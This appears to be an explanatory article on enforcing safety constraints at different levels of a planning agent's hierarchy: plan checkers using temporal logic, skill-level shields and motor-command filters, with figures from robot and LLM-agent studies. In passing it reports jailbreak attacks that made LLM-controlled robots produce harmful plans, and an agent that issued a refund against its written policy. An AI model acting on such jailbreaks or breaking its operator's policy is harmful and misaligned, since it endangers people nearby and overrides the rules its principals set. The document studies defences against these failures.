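# At which level of an agent's plan should safety constraints be enforced?

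## What are the levels of a plan, and what does it mean to enforce a constraint at one of them?

A planning agent is a robot or program that works out how to reach a goal and then carries out that plan. Most such agents represent the plan at several levels of detail at once. A household robot may have a five-step plan for making tea while its motors receive a new command every millisecond. A software assistant may set out to answer a complaint and then send a dozen requests to a file store and a mail server. These descriptions, from a few abstract steps down to individual commands, make up the agent's plan hierarchy.

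A safety constraint is a rule about what the agent must do or avoid while pursuing its goal. Designers can apply the rule at any level of the plan. They can reject an unsafe plan before the agent acts, restrict the behaviours it may choose from, or intercept individual commands. Roboticists, spacecraft engineers and developers of agents built on large language models (LLMs) have tried all of these. What each option can achieve depends on the information available at that level and on the kind of rule.

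### Three levels

The top level is the abstract plan, a short sequence or program of high-level steps that leaves out how the agent performs each one. The middle level consists of subgoals, which are intermediate states the agent tries to reach, and skills, which are reusable behaviours made of many small actions. A skill, called an option in reinforcement learning, runs until its own stopping condition is met. The bottom level consists of low-level actions, the smallest steps the agent issues. These are motor commands for a robot and tool calls for a software agent. A tool call is a structured request such as "open this file" or "send this message". A refinement of an abstract step is a concrete way of carrying it out at a lower level. For example, "Carry the cup to the table" has many refinements, which differ in route, grip and speed. A trace is the full sequence of states and actions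 in one execution.

Robot makers publish typical speeds for these levels. In Humanoid's *KinetIQ*, a control system for the company's wheeled and two-legged robots, the task layer works over seconds to minutes. A neural network for skills turns the task layer's instructions into target poses ten times a second. A whole-body controller tracks those poses 50 times a second, and the compliant motor layer beneath it runs 1,000 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 actions such as picking up a cup or closing a drawer. Each action took about four seconds, and the robot's lowest layer runs 1,000 times a second, so each action took roughly 4,000 rounds of actuator commands.

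The levels of a plan are distinguished by their vocabulary, meaning the things a description at each level can mention. Frequency alone does not identify a level. Figure's skill layer emits joint targets at 200 Hz, twenty times the rate of its counterpart at Humanoid. The four-legged robot in *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (2026) runs an LLM at about 1 Hz, a planner at 10 Hz, a movement policy at 50 Hz and joint control at 200 Hz. A software agent has no fixed clock.

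Humanoid deliberately builds in this separation. Its task layer works with discrete symbols and represents each of the robot's capabilities as a tool with preconditions and outcomes. The whole-body controller receives poses and joint feedback and has no representation of tasks or intentions. It also hides balance and dynamics from the layers above. *SLoSa* (2026), a project on small language models for robot planning, formalizes the upper level in the standard way. A planning problem consists of symbolic states S, actions A, a starting state, a goal G and safety constraints C. A plan is executable if each action's preconditions hold in the state just before it, and safe if the whole sequence of states satisfies C. The constraints can therefore refer only to what S contains, so if S has no symbol for the speed of the robot's hand, no check on the plan can limit that speed.

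### Two running examples

A person asks a kitchen robot to bring tea and clear the table, which stands in the next room. Three rules apply:

- Speed rule: the robot's hand moves slower than 0.25 m/s whenever it is within 0.5 m of a person.
- Hob rule: the hob is never on while the robot is out of the kitchen.
- Spill rule: the robot never carries liquid over electronics.

The speed limit has a precedent in factories. OSHA (1987), the American workplace-safety agency, cited a recommended maximum speed of 250 mm/s for industrial robots while a person programs them by hand. But the current international standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), does not cover service robots or household products, so the kitchen speed limit is only an illustration.

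The other example is an office assistant, an LLM agent with tools for reading files and sending mail. Its one rule, the record rule, is that no customer record may leave the company.

| Rule | Abstract plan | Subgoals and skills | Low-level actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | No speeds or distances | Intended route, perhaps an intended speed | Actual hand speed; distance to the person if a sensor feeds this level |
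| Hob | Order of "hob on", "hob off" and "leave kitchen" | Conditions under which each skill starts and ends | Robot's position; state of the hob only if a device reports it |
| Spill | That the cup holds tea | Object in hand and its destination | Exact path of the hand, but no labels for cup or laptop |
| Record | Purpose and rough order of the steps | Files and recipients a skill is likely to need | Exact file, text and address; earlier calls only if a log exists |

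In the bottom row, the robot's motor commands are numbers with no reference to tea or laptops, whereas the software agent's tool call usually contains a readable file name and address. "Low level" therefore means less readable information in a robot than in a software agent. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for evaluating the safety of robots that use foundation models, also divides constraints by level. Some can be checked from the high-level plan alone, while others need the trajectory that results when the agent expands the plan into actions.

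Designers can also move facts from one level to another. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for the spill rule in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*. Their robot arm built a labelled 3D map from camera images, and an LLM listed the objects that the held item must not pass above. The system turned each answer into a forbidden region, and a filter running at 45 Hz kept the robot's hand out of it. In a scene with a laptop and books, a person steered the arm while it held a cup of water. The arm violated at least one constraint in 59% of time steps with no filter and 42% with a filter that used only geometry. With the labelled regions, it violated none in this scene or any other they tested. When the arm held a dry sponge instead, the filter let it pass above the laptop.

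The result depends on which constraints the LLM lists. On a benchmark of more than 50 such constraints, the better prompting method found 99% of the true ones, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. The filter could not enforce a constraint missing from the list, and an unnecessary one would somewhat restrict the robot's movement. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) states the general requirement that a constraint specified during planning must be translatable into a form that the layer producing the actions can use.

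### Stating, checking and enforcing

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) splits work on agent safety into specification, verification and enforcement. Specification states the rule, in plain language or in logic. Verification determines whether a plan or trace satisfies it. Enforcement prevents a violation by blocking, changing or replacing what the agent proposes. The terms are easy to confuse because engineers use "runtime monitoring" both for a monitor that only reports a breach and for one that intervenes. An audit after the task isn't enforcement, because it can improve the next run but can't prevent a violation in the one that has finished.

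There is good evidence that stating a rule to a capable model does not enforce it. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a customer-service agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 a written policy that refunds go to the original payment method or to a gift card. When a simulated customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a PayPal refund, the agent tried to issue it. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) reports the same problem in robots controlled by language models, across 32 test scenes. Adding ready-made skills raised task success but did not make execution safer. The least safe configuration paired those skills with GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

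When a monitor finds that the next step would break a rule, an enforcer can respond in five ways. Suppose the robot is about to swing a full cup across a laptop. The enforcer can block that movement and wait for the next command. It can modify the command so that the cup passes to one side. Safety filters work this way, replacing a proposed motor command with the nearest one that keeps the system safe. The enforcer can also substitute another behaviour. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, gives the example of the Simplex architecture, which hands control from an advanced controller to a backup when safety is at risk. Finally, the enforcer can make the planner replan, or it can stop the task.

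The oldest response to an impending violation in the theory is to stop the program. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it just before a violation. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) added monitors that suppress single actions or insert new ones. Kamath and colleagues' enforcer intervenes while the LLM is still writing a tool call, and makes it generate again until the call complies or the retry limit is reached.

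Stopping a robot is not always harmless. If it stops in the next room with the hob on, the hob rule remains broken for as long as it stands there, so the enforcer has to act before the robot leaves the kitchen.

Any of these responses can be judged by two standards, which Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) call soundness and transparency in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*. An enforcer is sound if it prevents every violation, and transparent if it does not change compliant behaviour. Soundness is easy to achieve without transparency, because a robot that never moves satisfies all three kitchen rules.

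### States, histories and required steps

The speed rule applies to one state at a time, so the robot's current hand speed and distance are enough to check it. The hob and spill rules also apply to single states if the state includes the hob, the robot's location and what it is holding. If the robot cannot sense the hob from the next room, it must remember whether it turned the hob off, so the check depends on history.

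Enforcing the record rule requires a history of the assistant's actions. Sending a message to an outside address is usually harmless, but it is a breach if the assistant has just copied a customer's file into the text. Schneider gives nearly the same example, a policy that forbids sending messages after reading files. A machine with two states enforces it. The machine starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and then rejects every send. The definition of "send" must cover every way a message can get out, including obscure ones. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives another rule of this type, which requires approval for a specific object before any irreversible action on it.

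Even a complete log of calls can lack a fact needed to check a constraint. To enforce the refund policy, Kamath and colleagues had to let the monitor query the shop's database for the original payment method, which might never have appeared in the conversation.

Other rules require a future step, such as "after boiling the water, turn off the hob" or "answer every complaint". *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives precise definitions of the two terms computer scientists use to separate these rules from prohibitions. A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every trace σ that violates it has an initial part σᵢ that no continuation can make satisfy P. For example, once the robot has spilled tea on the laptop, nothing it does later can make the trace comply with a rule against spills. A liveness property is a rule that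 something required eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that αβ satisfies P. A rule that the robot must eventually bring the tea is a liveness property because the robot may still bring it, however long it has taken.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the kitchen request, the three rules are the safety part, and the requirements that the tea arrive and the table be cleared are the liveness part.

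The division matters because a monitor that can only watch and stop the agent can enforce only safety properties, as Schneider showed. However long it watches, it cannot establish that the tea will never come. A deadline turns such a demand into a safety property, because a failure to turn the hob off within ten minutes occurs at a definite time. But Basin and colleagues point out that a monitor can observe a clock tick and cannot prevent one, so halting the robot does nothing to meet the deadline. An enforcer that can insert actions, like those of Bauer and colleagues, could switch the hob off itself when time runs out. The distinction between observing and preventing also limits the hob rule. If a visitor lights the hob while the robot is in the next room, the robot's enforcer can detect the breach but could not have prevented it.

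The record rule, read strictly, falls outside both categories. Suppose the assistant writes to a supplier that a meeting is at ten, but would have written eleven if a customer's file had been different. The message then carries information from the file, although nothing in it looks like a customer record. Whether this has happened depends on what the assistant would have done in other possible runs, which, as Schneider notes, no test of a single trace can determine. Monitors handle such cases by enforcing a stricter rule that implies the intended one, such as a ban on all outside mail after the assistant opens a customer file. Under this approach, which Bauer and colleagues call conservative enforcement, the monitor also stops harmless messages.

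### How far ahead a check looks

The level of a check is the vocabulary it uses, and its horizon is how far ahead it checks. These vary separately, so a plan check does not necessarily have a longer horizon than a command check. The monitors in Schneider's analysis may handle steps as fine as memory accesses or as coarse as whole operations, but in either case they have no information about future steps.

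The speed rule shows what a longer horizon adds at the lowest level. Suppose the hand approaches a motionless person at 1 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 2 m/s every second. A check that compares only the current speed with the current distance allows this speed at 0.6 m, so the hand is still moving too fast when it reaches 0.5 m, where the limit is 0.25 m/s. Slowing from 1 to 0.25 m/s takes (1² − 0.25²)/(2 × 2), or about 0.23 m. A check that includes this braking model therefore intervenes at 0.73 m, using the same sensors and altering the same motor commands.

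With a suitable model, the horizon can be unlimited. The filter by Brunke and colleagues uses a control barrier function, which limits how fast the arm may approach a forbidden region. If the arm starts outside the region and every command respects this limit, the arm will never enter the region. This guarantee holds only to the extent that the models of the arm and its surroundings are correct, and the experiments used scenes in which nothing moved except what the robot held.

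Conversely, a check on an abstract plan can look only one step ahead, however long the plan is, if it tests each action's preconditions against the state just before that action. *SLoSa* evaluates its safety constraints separately, on the complete sequence. LLM agents that choose each step as they go may have no complete sequence to check. Dantas and colleagues found that runtime guarantees for such agents cover single steps or short horizons. ProbGuard, one system in their survey, extends the horizon by using a probabilistic model of the agent's behaviour to forecast violations. Its warnings are uncertain, whereas the barrier function gives a guarantee that holds if its model is accurate.

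## What can a check on a robot's abstract plan catch, and what does it miss?

A plan check compares the robot's intended steps with a safety rule before the robot carries them out. The rule usually starts as an ordinary sentence, such as "the hob is never on while the robot is out of the kitchen". Engineers turn the sentence into a formula, link its terms to things in the robot's surroundings, and compile it into a small state machine that accepts or rejects plans. The state machine always gives the same result for the same plan and scene description, whereas a language model asked whether the plan looks safe may give different answers.

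### From a sentence to a verdict

Most of these systems use linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every step", F means "now or at some later step", and U means "until". In LTL the hob rule is:

G(hob_on → in_kitchen)

In words, at every step, if the hob is on, the robot is in the kitchen.

The checker can't use the formula until its terms are grounded, that is, attached to a particular appliance and a particular room in the robot's map. The checker also needs a model of what each step does. For example, "switch on the hob" makes hob_on true, and "carry the tea to the next room" makes in_kitchen false.

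Software then compiles the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that moves between them as it reads the truth values at each step. The hob rule needs two states. The automaton starts in "compliant" and stays there as long as the hob is off or the robot is in the kitchen. Otherwise it moves to "broken", which has no exit. A plan passes if the run ends in "compliant". Here is the run for a plausible tea-making plan:

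| Step | Hob on? | Robot in kitchen? | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | Yes | Compliant |
| 1. Switch on the hob | Yes | Yes | Compliant |
| 2. Boil water and make tea | Yes | Yes | Compliant |
| 3. Carry the tea to the next room | Yes | No | Broken |
| 4. Return to the kitchen | Yes | Yes | Broken |
| 5. Switch off the hob | No | Yes | Broken |

The check finds the breach at step 3 before the robot moves. Adding a step between 2 and 3 to switch off the hob repairs the plan. The hob is then off when the robot leaves, so the automaton stays in "compliant" to the end.

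### The safety chip and RoboGuard

In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2024), Yang, Raman and colleagues attached a checker of this kind to robots controlled by an LLM. A person writes each rule in English. An LLM matches its references to objects and places to a fixed vocabulary and translates the rule into LTL, and an expert checks the formula. During the task, the planner proposes one action at a time, and the automaton checks whether it would break a rule. If it would, the chip blocks the action and an LLM explains the violation to the planner, which then chooses again. Without the explanation, the planner would probably propose something similar.

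Some of the tested rules require a later step, such as "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it." Stopping the robot cannot enforce these rules, but a finite plan has a last step, so the chip can check them then. When the planner marks the task as finished, the chip accepts only if the automaton has no unmet requirements.

Yang and colleagues first ran the chip in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with one to five rules per task. One set of tests used only rules about the order in which the robot could enter rooms. The other used rules about objects, in homes with about 105 objects each. With formulas that experts had verified, the chip prevented every violation in both sets, and the robot completed 98% of the tasks. When the rules were put in the planner's prompt instead, the planner obeyed them in only 54% of the room tests and 62% of the object tests, even with precise wording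 from the experts.

The next tests used a real robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, with two tasks and up to ten rules for each. The chip again prevented every violation, with a 98% task success rate. The planner with rules in its prompt was just as successful at the tasks but safe in only 34% of runs, and in none of those with more than five rules. In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. The chip aborted these, while the planners without it tried to finish and broke the rules.

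The perfect safety scores depend on generous assumptions. In the simulator, the chip read the location and state of each object directly from the software. In the Spot tests, the team assumed that the verified formulas contained no mistranslation and that nothing failed mechanically. The scores are therefore good evidence that the logical check works, but weaker evidence that a robot would stay safe if it misperceived its surroundings or dropped things.

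The safety chip also needs a person to write every specific rule. RoboGuard, from *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), starts from three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. A separate LLM applies these rules to the robot's current map, which is a graph of places and objects. For a map with a person and a doorway, it might write one formula that forbids going to the person and another that requires the robot to leave the doorway after entering it. This LLM does not receive the user's request, which makes it harder for a malicious user to influence the formulas.

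An automaton then tests the planner's proposal. If the proposal passes, the robot carries it out. If it fails, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that satisfies the safety formulas.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against prompts written to make LLM-controlled robots produce harmful plans. Their simulations used randomized maps of indoor and outdoor sites, with 210 trials per type of attack. The attack that worked best on the unprotected planner produced unsafe plans in 92% of trials. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%, and the robot could still do all the harmless tasks. On a real Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, the same attack worked in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it.

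### What only the plan reveals

Some dangers are obvious in the plan and hard to find anywhere else. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, give the example of a robot that has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. The request is harmless, and so are the arm movements that set a knife on a table. The danger comes from a step in the plan, which is choosing the table when there is a drawer.

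Zhang and colleagues built DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 tasks like this one. Each task includes conditions under which an action is dangerous, such as placing a knife on a table that a child can reach. The planner does not receive these conditions, and a program checks its plan against them. On a harder subset of 1,044 tasks, the best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of tasks but produced a dangerous one for about 28%. Among 18 open models, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose steeply with model size, while the share that avoided danger stayed between 38% and 57%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest model, yet nearly a fifth of its workable plans were dangerous. None of the models is newer than late 2025, so current rates may be better, but the results show that a model can become excellent at planning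 and still produce dangerous plans.

Checking the plan also gives the planner a chance to replace an unsafe plan with a safer one. For example, it can add steps to open a drawer, put the knife in and close it, whereas a filter that stops the arm above the table leaves the robot holding the knife. In DESPITE, models were more likely to choose a dangerous plan when the safe one needed more of these extra steps, so a rejection that explains the problem could be especially useful in those cases.

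The order of steps matters too, because the robot cannot undo some of them. In one DESPITE task, a kitchen robot salts a dish without first tasting how salty it is. A check on the plan can require the robot to taste the dish before adding salt.

*SLoSa* uses a plan checker even earlier, to train small planning models. The reward depends on whether a plan is unreadable, has unmet preconditions, violates a safety constraint, misses the goal or succeeds. This training improved results across model sizes and task types. It makes unsafe plans rarer but does not block those that remain, so the robot still needs a check at run time.

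### Wrong rules, missing rules and old maps

A checker can work perfectly and still enforce the wrong rule. Suppose the translator turns the hob rule into G(¬in_kitchen → F ¬hob_on), which means that whenever the robot is out of the kitchen, the hob must be off then or at some later step. The faulty tea plan now passes, because the robot switches off the hob at step 5.

Errors like this reduced both safety and task success when Yang and colleagues left out the expert review. In the simulator, the safety chip's safety rate fell from 100% to 84% for room rules and 94% for object rules, and task success fell to 76% and 88%. RoboGuard's formulas get no expert review. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped its LLM from reasoning in writing before it produced them, the attack success rate rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. In one example without the reasoning, the LLM wrote no rule about a person on the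 map and banned the robot from the doorway altogether.

*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the expert with a vote. The system has an LLM paraphrase each command 20 times, translates each paraphrase into a formula ten times, groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence, and keeps one from the largest group. Voting raised translation accuracy on drone commands from 88.4% to 98.0%. It can correct scattered errors, but not a misreading that most of the translations share.

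SELP applies the chosen formula while the planner is writing the plan. It gives zero probability to any step after which the automaton could no longer reach an accepting state. In simulation, 95.2% of its drone plans and 93.6% of its robot arm plans satisfied the full specification, compared with 84.4% and 73.2% for the safety chip. Failures to finish also lower these rates, so an exhaustive search for compliant plans scored only 84.6% on the drone tasks because it often ran out of time. SELP was also tested on a real drone, but only as a demonstration.

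*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reduced the memory required for this kind of constrained writing from over 107 terabytes to under 2 gigabytes by giving the model a compact vocabulary of whole actions. On a real tabletop robot, every plan met its encoded preconditions and goals by construction, but this guarantee doesn't cover anything the designers didn't encode.

Hazards that nobody has written a rule for are harder to catch. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system called SafeGate. An LLM looks for hazards in the command alone, then in the command together with the scene, and finally in light of what the system knows about the user. A fixed procedure matches the hazards to templates written by people, then authorizes the task, rejects it, or asks for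 more information or a new template. If the task is authorized, a logic solver checks the plan against conditions from the templates, and a monitor checks those conditions again during execution.

On a benchmark of 230 written commands, SafeGate accepted none of the unsafe ones and 93% of the safe ones. SELP accepted 26% of the unsafe commands and RoboGuard 39%. Obi and colleagues wrote the benchmark themselves, and SELP is designed to enforce rules contained in the command, not to discover unstated dangers. The comparison is therefore better evidence that pre-written rules have a gap than that any one system is best.

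Obi and colleagues' 30 simulated household scenarios show what checks on a robot's plan can miss. In ten of them, the robot lacked information it needed. For example, an instruction to bring someone a bottle breaks no rule, but the robot may not know what is in it. SELP and RoboGuard authorized all ten. In another ten, the action went smoothly but left a hazard, such as an object someone could later trip over. RoboGuard authorized all of these, while SELP rejected most of them. SafeGate blocked all 30 scenarios. However, it asked for clarification on only 28% of the ambiguous commands in the benchmark, and Obi and colleagues say this needs more work. Their trials on a real robot produced only qualitative results.

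A second LLM can also review the plan for unlisted hazards. *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SAFER, in which one LLM plans, another suggests safety corrections, and a third counts violations of 15 criteria in the resulting plan. On 40 simulated tasks for teams of robots, plans made with GPT-4o still had an average of 17 to 20 violations each, depending on the scene. With DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, the averages were 6 to 13. An LLM reviewer can notice a hazard that has no formula, but a plan it approves may still be unsafe, and the violation counts are also an LLM's judgement. SAFER also filters the motor commands. Khan and colleagues tried the system on two real robot arms working near a person.

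Even a correct and complete set of rules can fail if the scene changes after approval. A plan to leave a knife on the table may pass while the room is empty and become dangerous when a child walks in. RoboGuard reduces this risk by repeating its check as the robot updates its map. In one demonstration, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard had no relevant formula and let the robot explore. Once the robot detected someone and added them to the map, RoboGuard generated a formula against approaching that person and blocked the next plan. If the cameras had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no such formula to enforce. Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate, up-to-date map as one of the system's two main limitations.

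### Does most of the danger begin in the reasoning?

Focusing safety checks on plans makes the most sense if unsafe behaviour mostly begins there. *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark and safety system for robots controlled by LLMs, divides such a robot into a reasoning chain, which interprets the instruction and breaks it into actions, and an action chain, which controls movement. According to *SafeMind*, unsafe behaviour is most likely to originate in the reasoning chain, because the action chain does not fundamentally determine what the robot decides to do.

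The main evidence is an experiment that added three safety modules to a planner in turn. The instruction module finds written safety rules relevant to the request and gives them to the planner. The plan module finds further rules by comparing the draft plan with the scene. The action module examines the final list of actions and sends violations back for correction. The table gives the percentage of cases without a violation:

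| Modules in use | Dangerous instruction | Danger in the scene | Order of steps | Explicit rules, including deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6 | 37.2 | 54.5 | 77.6 |
| Instruction | 42.4 | 56.1 | 72.6 | 77.8 |
| Instruction and plan | 56.9 | 72.6 | 76.4 | 78.5 |
| Instruction, plan and action | 58.1 | 72.8 | 78.5 | 92.5 |

For dangerous instructions and scenes, nearly all the improvement came from modules that ran before the robot had a final list of actions. This supports *SafeMind*'s position for hazards that someone could recognize from the request and a picture of the room. The experiment's order favours these early modules, though, because the action module could be credited only with catching violations that they had missed.

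Explicit rules show the opposite pattern, mainly because some of them set deadlines. One rule requires the robot to pour oil into the pan no more than two steps after switching on the stove. A plan that puts "pour the oil" straight after "switch on the stove" can still break this rule, because the robot may first have to find the bottle, pick it up and open it, and each of these counts as a step. The coarse plan leaves these steps out, so it can't be used to check the deadline. Even with all three modules, the system met only 84% of timing rules, compared with 98% of rules about order.

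The larger weakness is that no robot moved in this experiment. The benchmark consists of instructions and generated images, the robot answers with a written list of actions, and an LLM judges the list. Even the action module works with phrases such as "pick up the egg" rather than motor commands. The test cannot detect harms that arise only in motion, so it provides no evidence that such harms are rare.

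Experiments by Brunke and colleagues on a real robot arm provide a test. In addition to the trials with the cup and the laptop, a person steered the arm while it held a lit candle near balloons and a paper towel. The arm violated a constraint in 50% of time steps with no filter, and in almost exactly as many with a filter that used only the shapes of objects. The filter with labelled regions prevented every violation, as it had with the cup. An abstract plan to move the candle from one end of the table to the other would be the same whether the path was safe or went beneath a balloon.

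Some hazards in the study don't depend on the path. In a kitchen, the filter also stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurized spray can on a stove. A plan check could have caught both, because the plan includes the destination.

*SafeMind* is therefore right that many dangers depend on meaning, including some that occur in motion. But a robot that recognizes the cup and the laptop when it plans can still carry the cup over the laptop, because "carry the tea to the table" doesn't specify a route. The kitchen speed rule is even harder to check, since the plan mentions no speeds. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for RoboGuard, noting that LTL may be the wrong language when safety depends on continuous motion. Approving an abstract plan protects against these dangers only if something also restricts how the robot can carry it out.

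## What is gained by enforcing constraints on subgoals and skills?

A check on a robot's choice of subgoal or skill covers a whole movement, such as carrying a cup across the room, before it begins. While the robot still has alternatives, the check can reject a behaviour that starts harmlessly but ends badly. If motor commands are only checked one at a time, the robot may be unable to stop by the time one looks dangerous.

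### Options and subgoal policies

Most research on this level comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its standard model of a skill is the option. As Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) explain in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, an option has three parts:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the agent may start the option
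- a policy, which selects a low-level action in each state
- a termination function β, which gives the probability that the option stops on reaching a given state

The option "carry the cup to the table" might start in any state where the robot holds the cup and stop when the cup is on the table. A high-level policy selects an option, usually lets it control the robot until the option stops, and then selects another. This arrangement is known as call-and-return. The high-level policy can then make only a handful of decisions over hundreds of low-level steps.

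With subgoals, the high-level policy produces a target state instead of selecting from a list, and a single low-level policy learns to reach whatever target it receives. Klissarov and colleagues treat the target as a label for an option, so "reach this corner" and "reach that corner" are two options that share one set of learned movements. Designers can test every skill on a fixed list in advance, much as developers of software agents can verify sub-plans before use, but a subgoal policy may produce a target that nobody has tested.

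### Scoring a whole skill

Probabilistic Option Shielding (POS) estimates how likely a skill is to stay safe from start to finish (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*). It extends an earlier shield that checks one action at a time. For that shield, people write rules such as "moving into a cell with a pedestrian is unsafe", and a program combines the rules with sensor readings to calculate p(s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s.

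POS multiplies these probabilities along the skill. The safety of option o, started in state s, is:

S(s, o) = E[p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ]

Here p₁ is the safety of the first step, n is the number of steps before the skill stops, and E is the average over all the ways the skill could unfold. The product assumes that, for a given sequence of states and actions, each step's safety is independent of the others'.

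Checking a whole skill can catch risk that builds up over steps that each pass on their own. If a skill takes 20 steps and each is safe with probability 0.99, the whole skill is safe with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. With a threshold of 0.95, a step-by-step check passes all 20 steps, while a check on the skill rejects it. The result depends on where designers draw the boundaries between skills, though. If they split the same movement into four skills of five steps, each skill is safe with probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, and passes.

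The same quantity has a recursive form:

S(s, o) = E[p(s, a) × (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × S(s′, o))]

In this equation, a is the skill's next action and s′ is the state that follows. If the skill stops in s′, only the safety of the current step counts. If it continues, the equation multiplies the safety of the current step by the safety of the remaining steps. Ascari and colleagues proved that if every skill stops within N steps, the equation has exactly one solution, and applying it N times to any initial guess produces that solution.

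An exact calculation would require the probability of every possible next state, which the agent does not know. It therefore learns an estimate Ŝ, called a safety critic, from the steps it takes. After each step, it puts the observed next state into the right-hand side of the equation to get a target y, and moves its estimate towards that target:

y = p(s, a) × (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × Ŝ(s′, o))

Ŝ(s, o) ← Ŝ(s, o) + α × (y − Ŝ(s, o))

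The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. Suppose a skill takes three steps, the first two are safe, and the third always runs into a pedestrian. All the estimates start at 0.5, and α is 1. The first run lowers the estimate for the third state to 0, the second run lowers the estimate for the second state to 0, and the third run does the same for the first state. The critic therefore needs three runs before it gives the skill a safety of 0 at the point where the agent chooses it.

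Finally, POS multiplies the high-level policy's probability of choosing each skill by the skill's estimated safety, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the agent would take a short route 70% of the time and a detour 30% of the time, and their estimated safeties are 0.82 and 0.99. After reweighting, it still takes the short route 66% of the time. If the short route's safety were 0.01, the agent would take it only about 2% of the time. POS has no threshold like the 0.95 above, so it suppresses very dangerous skills but only slightly discourages moderately risky ones. If every available skill is equally dangerous, the rescaling cancels the safety estimates and leaves the agent's probabilities unchanged.

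### Skill shields and one-step shields

Ascari and colleagues tested POS in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid, where the agent earns a reward only for reaching a fixed goal. The agent had four skills, each of which took it to the next intersection in one compass direction. In about half the episodes, it was school time and pedestrians stood on the shortest route.

On the smaller map, of 23 by 23 cells, the team simulated inertia by giving the agent a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action instead of taking the one it had chosen. All the methods learned an almost optimal route. Compared with an agent whose shield checked one action at a time, POS had 98% fewer violations with a pre-trained critic and 75% fewer with a critic that learned during the task. The one-step shield doesn't block an action until the agent is next to a pedestrian, and by then inertia may override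 the safe choice. The critic learns from journeys in which inertia carried the agent too far, so it can lower the estimate for a skill several cells earlier.

The 98% figure needs some care because the pretrained critic learned from steps the agent had already taken, which must have included unsafe ones for it to learn which skills lead to them. Unsafe steps are harmless in a simulator, but a robot meant for real streets would need somewhere safe to collect this experience.

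The large map had 43 by 43 cells and a military zone that the agent must never enter, so the safe route was a long detour. The agent with the one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. Its shield probably wasn't the main cause, because an agent that chose single actions without a shield also failed, while an unshielded agent with skills succeeded. Skills made the task learnable on this map, and POS made the learning safer. POS had close to zero violations with a pretrained critic. When the critic learned during the task, POS had 87% fewer violations than the unshielded agent with skills and 83% fewer than an agent with skills and an adjustable penalty for violations. The agent with the penalty committed about 770 violations in tuning runs of 500,000 steps, so an 83% reduction would still leave roughly 130.

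These results come from two grid worlds. Ascari and colleagues supplied the skills, assumed that the safety rules were correct, and gave the agent noise-free sensors. They compared POS with a shield that looks one step ahead, not with shields computed from a full model of the environment, like those in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which can account for distant consequences of a single action. The experiments therefore show that looking further ahead helps, but not that skills are the best place to do it when a good model is available.

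### Safe subgoals and unsafe paths

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) describes ITES, a method that applies safety constraints to both subgoals and the actions that pursue them. In the paper's maze tasks, the high-level policy sets a new subgoal every 20 steps.

At the subgoal level, ITES uses a neural network called the cost model to estimate the probability that a proposed subgoal is a safe state, and training favours subgoals with high estimates. Because the estimate is a probability, training also pushes subgoals away from the edges of unsafe areas. At the action level, a second network, the world model, predicts how the robot's state will change. During training, ITES uses it to simulate the low-level policy's next few steps, stops at a random point, and applies the cost model to the predicted state. Both measures shape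 what the agent learns but do not block unsafe actions at run time, so ITES makes violations rarer without enforcing the constraint as a strict shield does.

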